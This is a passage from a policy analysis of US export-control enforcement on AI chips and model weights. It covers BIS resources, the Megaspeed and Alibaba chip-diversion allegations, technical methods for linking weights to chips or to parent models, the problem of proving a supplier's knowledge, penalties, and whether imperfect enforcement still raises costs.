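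Twenty-eight of the servers contained Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. Most of the rest contained H100s or H200s. The United States began allowing H200 sales in December 2025, so whether an H200 server was exported illegally depends partly on when it arrived. At the usual eight chips per server, 400 servers hold about 3,200 chips, a twentieth of what Case B requires. The filings list the machines' locations but don't show what anyone trained on them.

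Nvidia said on 30 November that it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips. The software should help reveal a server that has moved from Johor to Shanghai, but it would not reveal that a customer in Beijing was using one that had stayed in Johor.

### BIS's staff and budget

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. That pays for all export controls, including those on machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals as well as chips. BIS has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years. About a dozen are export control officers posted abroad, who visit foreign buyers to check that they are using American goods as promised. For much of that time, a single officer covered most of South-East Asia.

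Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres and has approved another 62. An officer who visits one can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the export records. To find out who uses the servers remotely, the officer needs customer contracts, payment records and network logs, which the operator may be reluctant to hand over. In China, officers cannot visit without the Commerce Ministry's agreement.

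Even a site visit may not lead to quick action. American agents and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS added it to the Entity List 17 months later. The delay could reflect a careful investigation, a shortage of staff or a wish to avoid trouble in trade talks.

BIS has tried to pass some of the enforcement work to companies. Under its January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, a Chinese data centre that receives chips has to police its own customers for a foreign government. The November rule relies more on suppliers, data centres and foundries, which have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

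Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the November rule doesn't establish how much diversion new licence requirements would stop, compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The objection is fair, because BIS has to find staff to review the applications and check the additional customers that each new requirement brings.

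### Linking a weights file to its chips

A model's weights file does not identify the chips used to train it. If BIS obtained a file and suspected that the developer had used illegally supplied chips, it would need purchase records, data centre logs or a witness to link the file to those chips. A Chinese company might be unable to provide records even if it wanted to, because China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

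Researchers have proposed technical checks, but the most informative ones need the developer's cooperation. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, while the developer kept a detailed log of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the log and repeat parts of the computation.

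If a tenth of the chips in a data centre had worked on an undeclared run and had kept a fingerprint of it, inspectors would need to check only 44 chips at random to have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But chipmakers would have to build in the recording. Inspectors would also need a complete list of chips to sample from, and smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from it.

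Repeating the computation is also difficult because different kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently, and the differences accumulate during training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) avoided this problem by training at higher precision and recording how the original chip rounded certain results. Their repeat runs matched exactly across three kinds of Nvidia chip. The largest model they tested had 117 million weights, about 4,000 times fewer than a model with 500 billion. Because the method produces the same weights on every kind of chip, a match confirms the training steps but not which kind of chip performed them.

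Tracing one model to another is easier. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared the weights of 21 open models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. An investigator who can only send questions to a model will make more errors. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested that approach on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Of the models their test labelled as derived from another, 5 to 10 per cent were not, and the test missed 10 to 20 per cent of the models that were derived.

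Such a test could probably show that the Canadian company in Case D had built on the American model. That would not help BIS, because the American company had published the original. The test would be more useful if somebody stole a closed American model and sold a modified copy. A result from a test with an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent would justify opening an investigation, but a prosecutor would want much stronger evidence before bringing charges.

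### Proving what a supplier knew

BIS can impose a civil penalty for many violations without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law. But several of the most important rules here apply only if the supplier knew certain facts about the customer. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24, the data-centre control, applies only if the supplier has that knowledge at the time of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant violated the rules wilfully.

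#### Alibaba and the data centre in Johor

Megaspeed's business illustrates the difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, summarises how sources described it to The New York Times. Alibaba would promise to become a customer, and Megaspeed would use the promise to raise money, buy Nvidia chips and install them in other companies' data centres. Alibaba and its customers then used the chips remotely. Five people told the newspaper that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by the conglomerate YTL.

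Alibaba denies doing any military work. SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that YTL Power has denied helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls. These statements and the newspaper's account could all be true, because renting computing power to a Chinese company was probably lawful before November 2026. The legal question is whether Megaspeed bought the chips for its own rental business or for Alibaba.

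*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal records covering 110 contracts, deposits and other entries worth about $13.3 billion. The records list refundable deposits from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in March 2025 of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. That July, Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell modules for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, plus $136 million of components.

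If the machines were similar, Alibaba's deposits roughly covered the price of the hardware. A customer that pays the full price in advance looks more like a buyer than a renter. The records also show an order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips and a separate $445 million agreement to supply Alibaba's subsidiary with the same number of computing modules, which again suggests a purchase.

The amounts were large enough for frontier training. Speedmatrix's four largest listed orders of H100 and H200 servers total 6,516 machines, or about 52,000 chips at eight per server. Together, these chips could finish the training run in Case B in just under four months.

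These comparisons would give an investigator useful leads, but they don't prove a violation. Some entries overlap or amend earlier ones, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. When BIS listed Megaspeed in November, it only had to find a significant risk of diversion, not prove a violation.

#### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

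Proving knowledge is even harder when officials disagree about what the law was. BIS dates the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to November 2023. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for some chips to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, companies began to ask whether the moved requirement was suspended too.

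On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on getting the most advanced chips. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday, and said that the requirement had applied all along.

Some officials were concerned that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries outside China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Lawyers saw Washington's AI chip guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*.

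BIS has the better legal argument, because its announcement that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule did not clearly cancel an older requirement that the rule had only moved. But the dispute would help a supplier that sold chips to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary in, say, January 2026. In a civil case, the supplier could argue that BIS had not given fair notice. In a criminal case, a jury might doubt that the supplier wilfully broke a rule that some government officials thought had lapsed.

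BIS generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so sales from that period could still lead to one. Suppliers are most at risk if their emails show that they believed they needed a licence and shipped anyway.

### Reaching the defendant

American prosecutors have had most success against people and companies in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that the defendants had exported or tried to export. A Houston-area company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, and the authorities had arrested two other men in the United States. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, a Silicon Valley company, with scheming to divert servers to China. The company says it is cooperating.

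A foreign company with no American office can often ignore a summons, but it may still depend on American goods or banks. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data centre company DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after BIS listed it. Leasing space in a building does not obviously count as supplying an item subject to the EAR, so DayOne may have gone further than the law required, perhaps to protect its own supply of chips.

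BIS could not have visited every data centre operator in Malaysia itself, but the Malaysian government encouraged the same caution. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that the country's investment agency planned to advise all operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that BIS had listed.

If BIS restored its control on foreign-made weights, the French company in Case A would probably comply for similar reasons. The United States could not easily extradite the company's executives. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and selling the file to an Indian bank is not a crime in France. But BIS could issue a denial order, which forbids everyone to supply a named company with items subject to the EAR. A developer that needs new American-designed chips every year could not ignore such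 an order for long.

The Chinese developer in Case C has much less to lose. It uses Chinese chips, its main customers are at home, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. If it is already on the Entity List, as Z.ai is, a denial order would add little.

The developer's staff and investors are more exposed than the company. An engineer charged in the United States could face arrest in any country that would extradite her, and an American shareholder can't easily move out of reach of US law. These risks might deter some people from working for a developer or investing in it, but others can take their places.

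### Penalties and copied files

BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

Seagate's $300 million penalty was well below the maximum of roughly $2.2 billion, but BIS estimated that it was more than twice the company's net profit from the sales. Seagate agreed to pay it in instalments of $15 million a quarter over five years, according to Verdict, and its chief executive said that the company had believed it was obeying the law. BIS also required audits and imposed a suspended five-year denial order. If Seagate broke the terms, BIS could activate the order and stop the company from exporting American goods.

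That threat works because a hard-drive maker depends on continuing to ship goods. BIS could not get the 7.4 million drives back, but drives wear out, and Huawei would need somebody to sell it more. A buyer of model weights needs only one delivery. If the French company sold its file for $20 million in breach of a restored control, BIS could fine it up to $40 million, but the Indian bank would still have the model. Making the bank delete its copy would take an Indian court or the bank's agreement, and even then nobody could rule out other copies.

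If BIS also extended such a control to open releases, the maximum penalty for each violation would be about $375,000. The maximum is the greater of that amount and twice the value of the transaction, and a company that publishes its weights charges nothing for them. BIS could seek more by treating every download as a separate violation, but it might be unable to collect the money from a company in Shanghai.

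A settlement could require a developer to add safeguards to its next model, but that would not repair the copies already in circulation.

Penalties also take time. BIS announced the Seagate settlement 32 months after the first sale. At its usual pace, Moonshot could publish five more major models in that time. BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days and does not require a hearing first. In Case B, such an order could stop deliveries of chips and spare parts to the Malaysian operator while the model was still in training. It would do little if the operator already had all the chips it needed and they kept working.

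### Whether imperfect enforcement still raises costs

Supporters of the controls can concede most of these failures and still argue that the rules make computing more expensive and less reliable for Chinese developers. The price of smuggled chips partly supports this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight Blackwell chips were selling in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. But the same report estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

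If computing cost 50% more, the $280 million training run in Case B would cost $420 million. That could be too much for a start-up, but Moonshot could afford it after its $2 billion funding round. A large developer may find it harder to assemble 65,000 chips in one place unnoticed than to pay the higher price. Smuggling a few hundred servers at a time is better suited to small training runs and to running finished models.

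Fear of enforcement can also disrupt investment. In mid-November, before BIS had announced the data-centre rule, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The Business Times has since reported expected delays at two Chinese developers. But the bankers' figure covers the whole industry, so the halt also affected some data centres that never planned to serve a Chinese customer.

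Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips over a few years while US controls were in force, and Moonshot still produced a model close to the American frontier. This shows that a well-funded developer could work around the controls for several years, although Moonshot might have done better without them.

Imperfect enforcement is probably still worthwhile for chips, because a developer needs tens of thousands of them, each one is expensive, and stopping a tenth of the supply leaves the developer with a tenth fewer. This reasoning doesn't apply to weights. If the authorities stop nine attempts to send a file abroad but miss the tenth, the recipient still has the whole model.
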